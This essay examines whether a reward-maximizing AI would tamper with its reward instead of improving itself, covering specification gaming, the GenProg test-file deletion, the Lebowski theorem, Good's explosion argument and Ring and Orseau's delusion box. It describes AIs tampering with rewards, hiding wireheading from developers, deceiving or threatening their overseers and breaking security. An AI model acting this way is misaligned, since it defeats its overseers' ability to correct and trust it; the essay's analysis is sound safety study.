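# Would a reward-seeking AI wirehead rather than improve itself?

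## What reward, wireheading and self-improvement mean

Some people doubt that an AI could improve itself in a runaway fashion because they think it would lose the motive. They argue that an AI that works for a reward signal and can edit its own software would find it far easier to set that signal to its maximum than to become more capable, and would then have no reason to keep improving. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach jokingly called a short form of this idea the "Lebowski theorem".

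### Reward maximizers and utility functions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts in steps and receives a numerical score for its behaviour at each step, called the reward signal. Programmers choose the rule that produces this score, hoping that high scores will go to the behaviour they want, and the learning process makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

A *reward maximizer* is something more specific: an agent that chooses its actions for the total reward it expects to receive, whatever causes that reward. Among the plans open to it, it takes the one with the largest value of

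V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next one, and so on. E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by how probable the agent considers each one. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number below 1. A reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of an immediate one when γ = 0.9 and about 0.90 when γ = 0.99, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable model of an ideal agent, is a reward maximizer. A system trained with rewards may or may not be one, because training shapes behaviour and the definition concerns what the agent's choices aim at.

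For example, a cleaning robot with a dirt sensor might receive a reward of 1 at every step when the sensor reads zero, and 0 otherwise. Cleaning the floor takes ten steps, and for simplicity we assume the floor then stays clean forever. Covering the sensor takes one step and makes it read zero permanently. A plan that gets no reward for the first d steps and 1 at every step after that has the value γᵈ/(1 − γ), which gives the first two columns of figures below.

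| Plan | Total reward, γ = 0.9 | Total reward, γ = 0.99 | Total utility, γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean the floor | 3.5 | 90.4 | 3.5 |
| Cover the sensor | 9.0 | 99.0 | 0 |

A reward maximizer covers the sensor in both cases. Cleaning is worth 39 per cent as much as covering to the impatient robot and 91 per cent as much to the patient one. Patience narrows the relative gap but cannot make cleaning the better plan, because both plans lead to the same reward per step and covering gets there sooner. No plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for the impatient robot and 100 for the patient one. Once the cover is on, the robot collects the maximum reward at every step, so further effort adds nothing unless something threatens the cover. All this assumes a robot that can predict what a cover would do to its sensor, and a simpler machine might never come across the option.

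The last column belongs to a different kind of agent, one with a *utility function*: a rule that assigns value to states or histories of the world, as distinct from a received signal. Let U be 1 when the floor is clean and 0 when it is dirty, whatever the sensor reads. The robot now picks the plan with the largest value of

E[U(s₀) + γU(s₁) + γ²U(s₂) + …]

where s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states of the world at successive steps. The formula has the same shape, but the received reward has dropped out of it. The floor under a covered sensor stays dirty, so covering is worth nothing. This robot still relies on the sensor to find out how the floor is, and a person could deceive it by tampering with the sensor, but it has nothing to gain by deceiving itself. (To say that a machine of either kind "wants" or "prefers" something is only to say that its objective ranks that plan highest.)

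### The rats behind the word

The word "wireheading" refers to wires implanted in the brain. In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, was giving a rat quarter-second electric shocks through an electrode in its brain as it moved about an open enclosure. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had last been shocked, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). He and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats shock themselves by pressing a lever. They published the result in 1954 as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. According to a history of the idea in The Conversation, they reported a rate of 1,920 responses an hour, or about one every two seconds.

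Four years later, Olds (1958) gave a fuller account in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. His box had a pedal that closed an electric circuit, and each press gave the rat at most half a second of current and no other reward. Without current, rats pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, more or less by accident, and five times an hour or less after that. With current in a rewarding spot, they pressed it more than 200 times in the first hour, and as many as 7,000 times when the electrode was in one part of the midbrain.

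The science fiction writer Larry Niven used "wirehead" for a person who runs current into the pleasure centres of their own brain. Such characters appear in his story "Death by Ecstasy" (1969), and they usually die because they neglect everything else. AI researchers later applied the word to machines. The worry, as The Conversation describes it, is that an AI with access to its own source code could administer its own rewards.

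The Conversation reports that no rats died in the original experiments, although in the popular version they pressed the lever until they starved. This can only mean that none died of pressing, because Olds killed his animals afterwards to check where the electrodes were. A 1971 study, however, did seem to show rats starving themselves for stimulation. One of Olds's rats pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. How long rats kept pressing depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus continued for as long as they physically could. A rat with an electrode in the septal area of the forebrain pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had access for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours.

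Direct access to reward made Olds's rats persistent and quick to learn, which fits poorly with the picture of a wirehead as passive and content. Olds ran one group of hungry rats through a maze for brain stimulation and another for food. By the end, the stimulation group ran as fast as the food group, and its average time on the first run of the day had fallen from over 100 seconds to 12 in four days. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid between two levers. Well-fed rats running for stimulation put up with far more painful shocks than rats running for food after a day without eating. The analogy to an AI is limited, because a rat had to keep working each time the current stopped, whereas a program that overwrites a stored number may only need to do it once.

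It is also doubtful how much the rats enjoyed the stimulation. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, conclude that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the circuits involved, drives "wanting" and not liking. Most neuroscientists had believed for decades that dopamine makes rewards pleasant, after Olds and others announced that they had found the brain's "pleasure centers". Researchers can measure liking without making the animal work for anything, because rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two of the relevant brain regions never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet they reacted to a sweet solution in the mouth exactly as normal rats do. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food harder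 but liked it no more than before. According to *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction*, the lever-pressing rats' behaviour under hypothalamic stimulation is likewise evidence of wanting but not necessarily of pleasure.

This mostly simplifies the argument about AI. The reward in the formula above is a number, and a machine doesn't need to enjoy it. The argument depends on whether the number determines the machine's choices, and on what the machine would do once the number could go no higher. The rat experiments can't answer the second question because the current always ran out.

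### Wireheading, reward tampering and specification gaming

Writers on AI use these terms loosely. The Conversation, for instance, treats "wireheading", "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as names for one glitch. The terms differ in what happens to the scoring process, and those differences matter a good deal when asking whether self-improvement would stall.

*Specification gaming* means scoring well through a loophole in the task as written, without tampering with the scoring process. In 2016 researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for picking up items along the course. The agent found a spot where it could circle and collect items indefinitely, and it never finished the race. The game counted the items correctly, but the researchers had chosen a reward that didn't depend on finishing.

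*Reward tampering* means changing the process that produces or delivers the reward signal, instead of doing what the designers meant the signal to measure. For example, GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolving variants of it, was once given a test that compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg deleted the file, and the test passed. This does not imply that GenProg planned to cheat, because evolutionary search tries many changes and keeps those that score well.

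*Wireheading* is reward tampering in which the agent keeps its reward signal at or near the maximum. The cleaning robot wireheads if it covers its sensor and leaves the cover on. A program wireheads if it writes the highest possible value into the memory location where its reward arrives and keeps it there. An agent can tamper without wireheading, for example by altering one test result and then going back to work.

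The sceptic's argument applies only to wireheading. An agent that games its specification may still gain from greater capability, since a boat that circles faster picks up more items. An agent that tampers occasionally still has to earn most of its reward. An agent runs out of reasons to improve only when it already receives the maximum reward and has no prospect of losing it.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

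The reasoning that the sceptics want to block goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked as a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he argued in a few lines that a machine better than people at everything intellectual would also be better at designing machines. With the unstated steps written in, the argument runs:

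1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine could design machines better than any that people can design, including machines better than itself.
4. The machine is motivated to do this, or someone who directs it is.
5. Each improved machine can repeat the step, and the gains do not shrink or slow down so much that the process peters out.
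6. So there is an intelligence explosion, a rapid and compounding rise in machine capability, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good's text contains only the first three steps and the conclusion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) quotes the passage, in which Good goes straight from saying that the machine "could design" better machines to saying that there "would then unquestionably be" an intelligence explosion. The argument needs steps 4 and 5 to get from "could" to "would".

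Most published scepticism targets steps other than step 4. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, mentions two common strategies: questioning whether general intelligence is a coherent notion, and denying that machines will reach the human level any time soon. He himself attacks step 5. An explosion needs extraordinary growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine takes 7.5 months to become twice as intelligent as it was at the start. After 17.9 months it is a thousand times as intelligent, and its intelligence rises without limit as the eighteenth month ends. Thorstad replies that good ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and chip capacity kept doubling only because of huge increases in labour and capital. If he is right, a machine could try as hard as possible to improve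 itself and still improve slowly.

The wireheading argument could hold even if Good is right about all of that. According to the argument, the machine would not try to improve itself, even if it could and the effort would be worthwhile. Good did give some thought to the machine's dispositions. In the longer version of the passage on Bookmate, he calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. But that condition is about obedience to people, and it leaves open whether the machine has any drive to improve.

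Step 4 can also hold without such a drive. If engineers assign an AI to design its successor, the motive for improvement is theirs. The sceptic then also has to show that the AI would abandon the assigned work to tamper with its reward, and that it would be able to do so.

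## The argument that a reward-seeking AI would tamper and stop improving

The best-known statement of the sceptic's case is Joscha Bach's tweet that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". This claim is called the Lebowski theorem, after the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose hero avoids effort wherever he can. Bach gave no definitions or proof, so it is an aphorism rather than a mathematical theorem. The tweet was in circulation by April 2018, when Handelman (2018) reposted it in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’*. Handelman took it from the blogger Jason Kottke, who had introduced it as tongue-in-cheek in *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*.

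Kottke presented the tweet as an answer to the *paperclip maximizer*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom uses it to illustrate the danger of a badly chosen goal. The machine keeps improving itself to make more paperclips, and eventually turns the Earth and parts of space into paperclip factories. On Kottke's reading of Bach, the machine would foresee how much work this involved and would instead alter itself until it no longer cared about paperclips. The example doesn't suit the sceptic's argument well, because if the machine values paperclips themselves, it has a utility function, and altering itself this way would leave it with fewer paperclips. The argument is stronger for a machine that works for a reward signal, like the cleaning robot that covers its sensor.

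Kottke later added a forerunner from Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971). Lem's narrator reads a history of computing that describes "Chapulier's Rule", the law of least resistance. Under this rule, a dull machine does whatever people tell it to do, while a clever one first compares doing the task with finding a way out of it and takes whichever is easier. Some of Lem's computers pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them alone. The passage doesn't mention a reward signal, so it leaves open why a machine would avoid work. Bach's version suggests that the machine was working only for the reward.

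Four years before the tweet, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described a more sober version of the argument in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), attributing it only to "some". In this version, a system able to understand and change itself would stop doing anything useful to people, because it could get its reward directly by producing "counterfeit utility". Nobody would then have a reason to pay for such machines. Yampolskiy compares this with forgers who print money and students who bribe teachers or hack into school computers to change their grades, all of whom get the reward without doing the work it was supposed to measure. He himself concludes only that wireheading in self-improving machines above a certain capacity is an unsolved problem.

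People on internet forums have made the argument more concrete. They argue that an AI able to kill everyone on the way to its goal could more easily bribe a programmer to change its code, or flip the bits of its score with gamma rays. One variant treats tampering as a safeguard, because a machine on its way to becoming dangerous would reach its own reward first and stop there. Engineers who make the reward harder to reach may therefore be removing that safeguard.

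People also apply the term "wireheading" to cases it doesn't fit. *How AI Agents Cheat* (2018) quotes Kottke applying it to game-playing programs, though he granted that they hadn't necessarily hacked their reward functions. One of the programs paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing, which was specification gaming rather than wireheading.

### The argument in five premises

Neither Bach nor Yampolskiy lays the argument out step by step. To reach a conclusion about self-improvement, it needs something like the following:

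1. The system is a reward maximizer.
2. It can alter that signal.
3. Altering the signal costs it less than becoming more capable.
4. Once the signal is at its maximum, further capability adds nothing.
5. All of this holds for every system that could drive the process of improvement.
6. So recursive self-improvement stalls.

The sceptic has good reason to think that if one of these premises holds, the others do too. To improve itself, a machine needs to understand how it works and have the access to change its own workings. It will then also know where its reward comes from, and can probably change that too. Overwriting a stored number is a single operation with a known result, whereas making itself more intelligent is a research project that might fail. So any machine that can begin improving itself already has an easier way to get all the reward that improvement could bring.

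Bach's word "harder" needs to be qualified in this argument, because a reward maximizer doesn't dislike effort as such. In the formula for V, effort matters only if it delays or reduces reward, so the machine will take on an enormously difficult task if that task yields more reward than the alternatives. The sceptic's argument requires that no task yield more reward than tampering, just as cleaning never gave the robot more reward than covering its sensor.

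### What tampering costs and earns

Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so the most any plan can earn in total, after discounting, is again 100. An AI now earns 0.6 per step. It could spend 50 steps improving itself, earning 0.3 per step because it has less time for its ordinary work, and then earn 0.9 per step permanently. Or it could spend 5 steps breaking into the place where its reward arrives, earning nothing while it does so, and then receive 1 per step permanently.

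| Plan | Reward per step | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on as before | 0.6 throughout | 60.0 |
| Improve | 0.3 for 50 steps, then 0.9 | 66.3 |
| Tamper | 0 for 5 steps, then 1 | 95.1 |
| Improve, then tamper | 0.3 for 50 steps, 0 for 5 steps, then 1 | 69.4 |

The formula used for the cleaning robot gives the tampering plan a value of 0.99⁵ × 100, or about 95.1. For the improvement plan, 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605, so the first 50 steps, with a reward of 0.3 each, contribute 0.3 × (1 − 0.605) × 100, or about 11.8. The later steps, with a reward of 0.9 each, contribute 0.9 × 0.605 × 100, or about 54.5.

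Improvement yields more reward than carrying on, as Good's argument requires, but tampering yields much more than either. Tampering would still beat improvement if it took as many as 40 steps. If a failed attempt led engineers to switch the machine off, so that it received no more reward, the 5-step attempt would still beat improvement unless the chance of failure was above about 30 per cent.

The margin is this wide mainly because the machine gets well below the maximum reward without tampering. A more successful improvement would narrow it only a little. If the 50 steps led to a perfect reward of 1 per step, the plan would be worth about 72, and tampering would still be better if it took 32 steps or fewer. A more patient machine would be more willing to tamper. With γ = 0.999, it would choose tampering over the original improvement plan even if tampering took 138 steps, because it gives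 more weight to the long future in which it gets 1 per step instead of 0.9.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But tampering is the correct choice for a reward maximizer with these options, so the sceptic's argument doesn't assume that the AI is lazy or short-sighted.

### Where the argument can fail

The argument assumes that the machine is a reward maximizer. If it has a utility function instead, the table's row for tampering no longer describes anything it values, and improving itself can again be its best plan. Yampolskiy thought in 2014 that reinforcement learners of that time cared only about the reward signal. But the law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, points out that developers will discard AIs that show outward signs of wireheading early in training. A machine that aims directly at its reward is therefore less likely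 to survive long enough to improve itself, although he notes that one that hides what it is doing could still survive.

The argument is more complicated when a machine can't reach its reward signal. (This case doesn't arise in Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's formal model, where the agent has a "delusion box", a device that lets it choose what it observes.) If the AI in the example has no way to tamper, its best plan is to improve, which is worth 66.3. But if the 50 steps of improvement would make it capable enough to break in, its best plan is the last one in the table, to improve first and tamper afterwards, which is worth 69.4. Blocking access to the reward signal therefore gives a reward maximizer a motive to improve until it can break in. It still stops improving after that, but at a higher level of capability.

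Scott Alexander, writing on Slate Star Codex in 2015, expected that AIs as clever as dogs wouldn't learn to hack their own reward mechanisms and that human-level ones might not be able to either, but that a superintelligence would know exactly where to look. Yampolskiy similarly expects that hiding or hardwiring the reward function would work against machines below the human level. It would probably fail against superintelligent ones, which could break the security, get at the reward through a third party, or influence the designers who had restricted their access.

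If this is right, the intelligence explosion will have largely taken place by the time the machine can tamper, which is too late for the sceptic's argument. Bach's aphorism has the same problem when people use it against an intelligence explosion, because it is about an AI that is already superintelligent. It might be a reason to expect such a machine to be idle, but it doesn't show that the machine won't come about. The sceptic has to argue that tampering becomes possible early, and the best support for this is the point that self-improvement and tampering need the same access. Engineers can try to separate the two, as Doug Lenat did when he put the reward code of his self-modifying program Eurisko where the program couldn't change it. A machine that designs a successor instead of changing its own code may not need access to its own reward.

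Improving can also yield more reward than tampering. If the AI in the example needed only 5 steps at 0.3 to reach a level at which it honestly earned 1 per step, improving would be worth 96.6, slightly more than tampering. But if honest work never earned more than 0.9 per step, the same quick improvement would be worth only 87, less than tampering. So the premise that tampering yields more is fairly safe wherever the task is hard enough that even a very capable machine falls short of a perfect score. It is weaker for easy tasks, but a machine that already earns the maximum honestly has no reason to improve either, which also supports the sceptic's conclusion.

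The sceptic also assumes that the signal has a maximum, but designers might not give it one. Alexander describes an AI built to cure cancer that hacks the module which counts its successes and sets the count to the highest number its memory can hold. It then seeks more memory to hold higher numbers. A superintelligent machine might take over the world's computers to get it, or turn other things into computers. Yampolskiy lists a similar scenario in which a machine converts the matter of the universe into memory for one growing number.

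The incentive to add memory could be strong, because each extra binary digit roughly doubles the largest whole number that a memory can hold. An agent with γ = 0.99 would gain by going up to 68 steps without reward if that doubled every later reward. Even after tampering with its reward, such a machine has a use for greater capability as long as it can find more memory. Designers can avoid this problem by fixing the range of the reward in advance, as in the worked example, though a machine that can rewrite its reward may also be able to rewrite the range. Even with a fixed maximum, the machine might benefit from greater capability to protect a signal that it has captured.

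The fifth premise is the most demanding, because an intelligence explosion needs only one line of machines that keeps improving, so the sceptic has to exclude every such line. If each capable AI independently had a 90 per cent chance of wireheading, the chance that all of 22 such AIs would do so is below 10 per cent. Yampolskiy argues that among competing machines, those that wirehead would stagnate while the others went on improving themselves into the next generation. He expects this pressure to work at or below the human level. A superintelligent machine would be more likely to have no rivals, in which case competition would not keep it from wireheading.

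The sceptic's best answer is that the cases aren't independent. If developers train all of their most capable systems with rewards, and if this reliably produces reward maximizers, then all of these systems share the flaw and trying 22 times is no better than trying once. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on a claim about what training produces. It also overlooks how developers would respond. Yampolskiy reports the opinion that investors would eventually lose interest in machines that pleasure themselves and do no work. They might, but a machine that avoided this would be extremely valuable, so it seems more likely that developers would shut down the useless one, change the design and try again.

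### The charge of inconsistency

Sceptics also have an argument about the assumptions of people who worry about AI, who often warn that a machine will pursue the goal its designers wrote down rather than the one they meant. Yampolskiy gives the example of a superintelligent machine told to make all people happy. It might notice that happy people tend to smile, and force everyone to have plastic surgery that fixes a smile on their faces.

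The usual reply to the wireheading argument is that the machine would understand its goal well enough not to tamper. Yampolskiy, who describes this reply as a consensus among researchers, quotes Steve Omohundro's example of a chess machine that counts the games it has won. Omohundro holds that the machine wouldn't simply raise the count, as long as its internal model correctly represents what it means to play and win a game of chess.

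The sceptic sees a double standard. A machine that understands winning well enough to reject every way of faking a win should also understand happiness well enough to reject the surgery, which would make it safe. If designers can't get the machine to respect what they meant by "happy", it is hard to see how they could get it to respect what they meant by "win", since the number it received in training was the count. A machine that respects neither meaning would raise the count and stop, so it wouldn't pursue a disastrous goal across the solar system either.

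This argument fairly challenges the assumption that a capable AI will look past its reward to the goal its designers intended, but its two cases aren't the only possibilities. A machine might know what its designers meant and have no motive to act on it, or it might have acquired a goal that is neither the reward nor what they meant. Salib describes an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests in a virtual environment, using one key per chest. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It behaved as if keys were valuable in themselves. This was a small system, and its behaviour may have been more like a habit than a goal, but the example shows that a machine can fail to learn its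 designers' goal without pursuing its reward signal instead.

The worry can also be justified even if designers sometimes succeed. Specifying goals could be difficult and still result in some machines that wirehead, some that do what people meant, and a few that have a stable and harmful goal about the world.

The charge also bears less on self-improvement than on danger. A machine that understands and respects what its designers meant may be perfectly safe, but nothing prevents it from improving itself, and its designers might well ask it to. A sceptic who uses the charge to argue against an intelligence explosion therefore still has to show that the machine would care about the reward count rather than what its designers meant.

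Yampolskiy also doubts that capable machines will leave their rewards alone. He imagines a machine that wrongly predicts the consequences of changing its own reward function one time in 100. If it made trillions of decisions per second, it would go wrong as soon as it was turned on. But he counts all of those decisions as decisions about whether to rewrite the reward function, which a cautious machine would face only rarely. A mistaken change could also just as easily give the machine some other strange goal as lead it to wirehead.

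His other suggestion is that a machine that fully understood its own design might conclude that its overall aim was to fulfil goals in general, and so give itself an easier one. But it isn't clear where this general aim would come from. A machine that ranks plans by how many chess games they would win would rank the plan of adopting an easier goal the same way.

### Machines that lack the motive to build successors

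*The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), helps place the wireheading argument among other objections to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers uses "AI+" for an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. In his version of Good's argument, each AI can create another that is significantly more intelligent than itself. "Absent defeaters", it will do so, and after enough repetitions there will be AI++.

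A *defeater*, in Chalmers's sense, is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He assumes that someone who can do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. Defeaters are therefore either situational, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources, or motivational, meaning that the motivation is missing or a contrary one interferes. Wireheading would be a motivational defeater, and it would break the chain at the first machine that gained control of its own reward. Thorstad's objection that good ideas get harder to find is of a different kind, since it concerns how much each machine can do, whatever its motives.

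Chalmers thinks that if anything defeats an intelligence explosion, the cause will most likely be motivational. This gives the sceptic some support, especially since Chalmers takes the prospect of an explosion very seriously. He also allows that an AI+ may be intelligent enough to realize that creating successors isn't in its interests, as a machine with its reward signal already at maximum would. But he finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters. Even if the sceptic is right about wireheading, that wouldn't refute Chalmers's argument, which concludes only that there will be AI++ if there are no defeaters.

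Chalmers also considers a reply to the objection that AIs might lack the motivation to build more intelligent machines. A single AI+ that greatly valued creating them might be enough to make the explosion inevitable. He accepts that this may well be right if that machine is the first AI+. If others came before it, they might control it and prevent AI++. But if those earlier machines had wireheaded, they would have no reason to interfere unless the newcomer threatened their reward.

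Two other arguments, easily confused with the wireheading argument, conclude that an AI might decline to improve itself because it could lose control of a more capable successor. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) uses an economic model in which more powerful agents can seize everything that weaker ones own. A paperclip-making AI starts with no power. Gans assumes that it can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that it can gain power only through one that specializes in accumulating power. Such a specialist would spend all the resources it could get on becoming more powerful, leaving the paperclip AI with no paperclips instead of some. The paperclip AI therefore leaves the specialist off. It does switch on AIs that specialize in research, because they can't take its resources, so self-improvement continues to that extent. Gans acknowledges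 that the result may not hold if a single AI can improve itself while remaining committed to its original goal.

Salib considers Gans's assumptions too strong and argues that a wider range of AIs would be reluctant to improve themselves. In his example, an AI values bending metal into paperclips because bending earned it rewards in training. It could train a more capable successor with the same reward, but the successor might discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to value casting. The first AI would regard this as a disaster. Salib therefore expects AIs to recognize the danger of self-improvement before they learn how to make sure a successor shares their goals. He predicts that if AIs have their way, progress will pause at roughly the human level until they solve this problem.

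Solving the alignment problem would remove the fear in both of these arguments, and self-improvement could then resume. It would make no difference to a wirehead, which stops because it has nothing left to gain. The metal-bending AI also differs from a pure reward maximizer, since it objects to its successor only because it cares about something other than the reward they share. A pure reward maximizer would not object, because the casting machine would bring in more reward. The maximizer would also have less need of a successor if it could set the reward itself.

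## What the AIXI models prove about tampering

In the worked example, tampering had a large lead over honest work, but the numbers were invented. Researchers who study AIXI have considered the general case and mostly concluded that a reward maximizer would tamper. But their results concern an agent that is already as intelligent as possible, so they are hard to apply to a machine deciding whether to become more intelligent.

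### AIXI's action rule

AIXI and its environment take turns. At each step the agent outputs an action a and receives an observation o, which includes a reward r between 0 and 1. The record of all the actions and observations so far is the history h. The environment can be any computer program, and AIXI doesn't know which one it faces. The following version of its rule simplifies the notation of Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). AIXI takes the action a for which v(ha) is largest, where

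v(ha) = Σ ρ(o | ha) × v(hao), summed over every possible observation o

v(h) = r + the largest v(ha) over all actions a

ρ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|), summed over every program q that fits the history h

The first line defines the value of an action. AIXI calculates how good its position would be after each possible observation, then averages the results, weighting each by the probability it assigns to that observation.

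The second line defines the value of a history as the reward just received plus the value of the best next action. Since v appears on both sides, the calculation repeats for each later step, adding up rewards until it reaches a fixed number of steps ahead, called the horizon. The horizon serves the same purpose here as the discount factor γ. AIXI assumes it will choose the best action at each of these future steps.

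The third line defines the probabilities. A program fits the history if it would have produced exactly the observations received, given the actions taken. AIXI gives each program that fits a weight of 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. The probability ρ(o | ha) is the total weight of the fitting programs that predict o, divided by the total weight of all fitting programs.

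For example, suppose that only two programs still fit, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9 and the longer one 1/9. AIXI's ordinary work earns 0.5 per step under both programs. Pulling a lever instead earns nothing under the shorter program and 1 every time under the longer one. One pull would show which program is right, but would lose half a point if the lever turned out to be useless. The rule makes AIXI pull the lever if its horizon is longer than eight steps, because it then has enough time to benefit if the lever works. With a shorter horizon, it keeps working and never learns which program is right.

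AIXI can't be built, because it has to consider infinitely many programs and no computer can work out in general which of them would ever produce an output. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, credits Hutter with proving that AIXI maximizes expected future value and that it is uncomputable. AIXI is useful as a standard of ideal behaviour because nothing it is shown to do can be due to a lack of intelligence.

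The rule ranks plans by the rewards they bring, regardless of how those rewards come about. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, compares the reward to bars on a screen that AIXI tries to make as high as possible. If Bob rewards AIXI by pressing a button, AIXI might help him, but it could also threaten him, deceive him or get somebody else to replace him.

### The delusion box

The wiki article *Delusion Box* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with an earlier argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau's contribution was a general model of how an agent might do this. They divide the world into an inner environment and a delusion box, which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent change its own inputs. A step in their model goes as follows:

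1. The agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program for the delusion box.
2. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action with an observation. It can't read the box's program.
3. The observation passes through the box, which runs the program on it.
4. The agent receives the result, including the reward.

At first the box leaves every observation unchanged. The agent can leave it that way or program it to show something else. Ring and Orseau ask what four agents would do. All four plan as AIXI does but value different things.

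| Agent | What it values | Uses the box to deceive itself? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each observation | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

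The reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is a special case, can program the box to output a reward of 1 at every step. Without the box, it earns an average of r̄, which is less than 1. It may not be sure that the box exists, so let P be the probability it assigns to this. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at worst nothing if it doesn't, so its expected reward per step is at least P. If it ignores the box, it gets r̄ if the box exists and at best 1 if it doesn't, which makes at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore certain to be better once

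P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that earns 0.6 per step honestly will use the box by the time it is 71 per cent sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91 per cent sure. A more successful agent may need to be surer because it would give up more reward if it were wrong. But these figures are upper limits. The lever in the earlier example works like a delusion box, and AIXI could be willing to pull it when P was only 1/9, because a single pull would show whether it worked and AIXI could go back to work if it didn't.

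The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. When honest work would take ten steps and the box could show a convincing success in three, the agent will use the box if P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 per cent. Ring and Orseau define this agent's goal entirely in terms of its observations, so a fake success satisfies it as fully as a real one. The result therefore does not show that an agent would deceive itself if its rule valued states of the world, like the cleaning robot's.

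The prediction-seeking agent uses the delusion box because the real world is hard to predict. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half the weight of the programs that still fit, so the agent makes roughly 10 errors in learning an environment with a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, and more in a more complicated one. Learning only that the box exists takes fewer errors. The agent can then program the box to show a fixed sequence, which it can predict without further errors.

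The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, keeps observing the real world. It can learn that the box exists from observations it wrote itself, but it can't learn anything about the inner environment from them, so relying on the box would prevent it from ruling out any further possibilities. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the best basis for a general AI. Even if it is, it wouldn't help someone who wanted the machine to do a particular job.

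Ring and Orseau also point out that the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations to deceive themselves, which blinds them to the world. The reinforcement-learning agent only needs to replace the reward and can leave the rest of each observation intact. It can therefore still reason and see what is happening around it, so the comparison with a drug user is misleading. This ability becomes important when something threatens the box.

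### How much the argument proves

"Prove" is slightly too strong a word for these results. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" supported by "arguments", and Hibbard, who doesn't dispute the conclusion, describes the arguments as "not complete proofs though they are written formally". He adds that the arguments don't depend on AIXI's way of weighting programs by length, so they apply to any agent that plans this way to maximize observed rewards, whatever it initially believes about its environment.

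The calculation for the reinforcement-learning agent is simple and hard to fault, but the assumption that P will become large enough is weaker. Hibbard says that the agent can bring P as close to 1 as it likes by exploring. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored and that P is as high as the argument needs. But an agent that plans for reward explores only when it expects exploring to increase its reward. Elsewhere in their paper, Ring and Orseau use a proof technique developed for AIXI to show that an agent can permanently stop trying an action that looks bad. An AIXI with a horizon shorter than eight steps would likewise never pull the lever, even if the lever worked.

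It is more accurate to say that a reward maximizer will use a delusion box if it has good reason to believe one exists. *Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence*, a 2020 paper, makes a stronger claim, citing Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" to explain why AIXI couldn't be made to solve arbitrary tasks. That claim is plausible for an agent with a long horizon in a world with many ways to tamper, but Ring and Orseau's 2011 argument doesn't establish it for every environment.

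The agent also needs no time to reach the box, nobody guards it and, in this part of the paper, nothing can harm the agent while it uses the box. These simplifications are reasonable if the question is whether the agent has an incentive to tamper. They matter much more for the sceptic's argument, which depends on how slow, difficult or dangerous tampering is.

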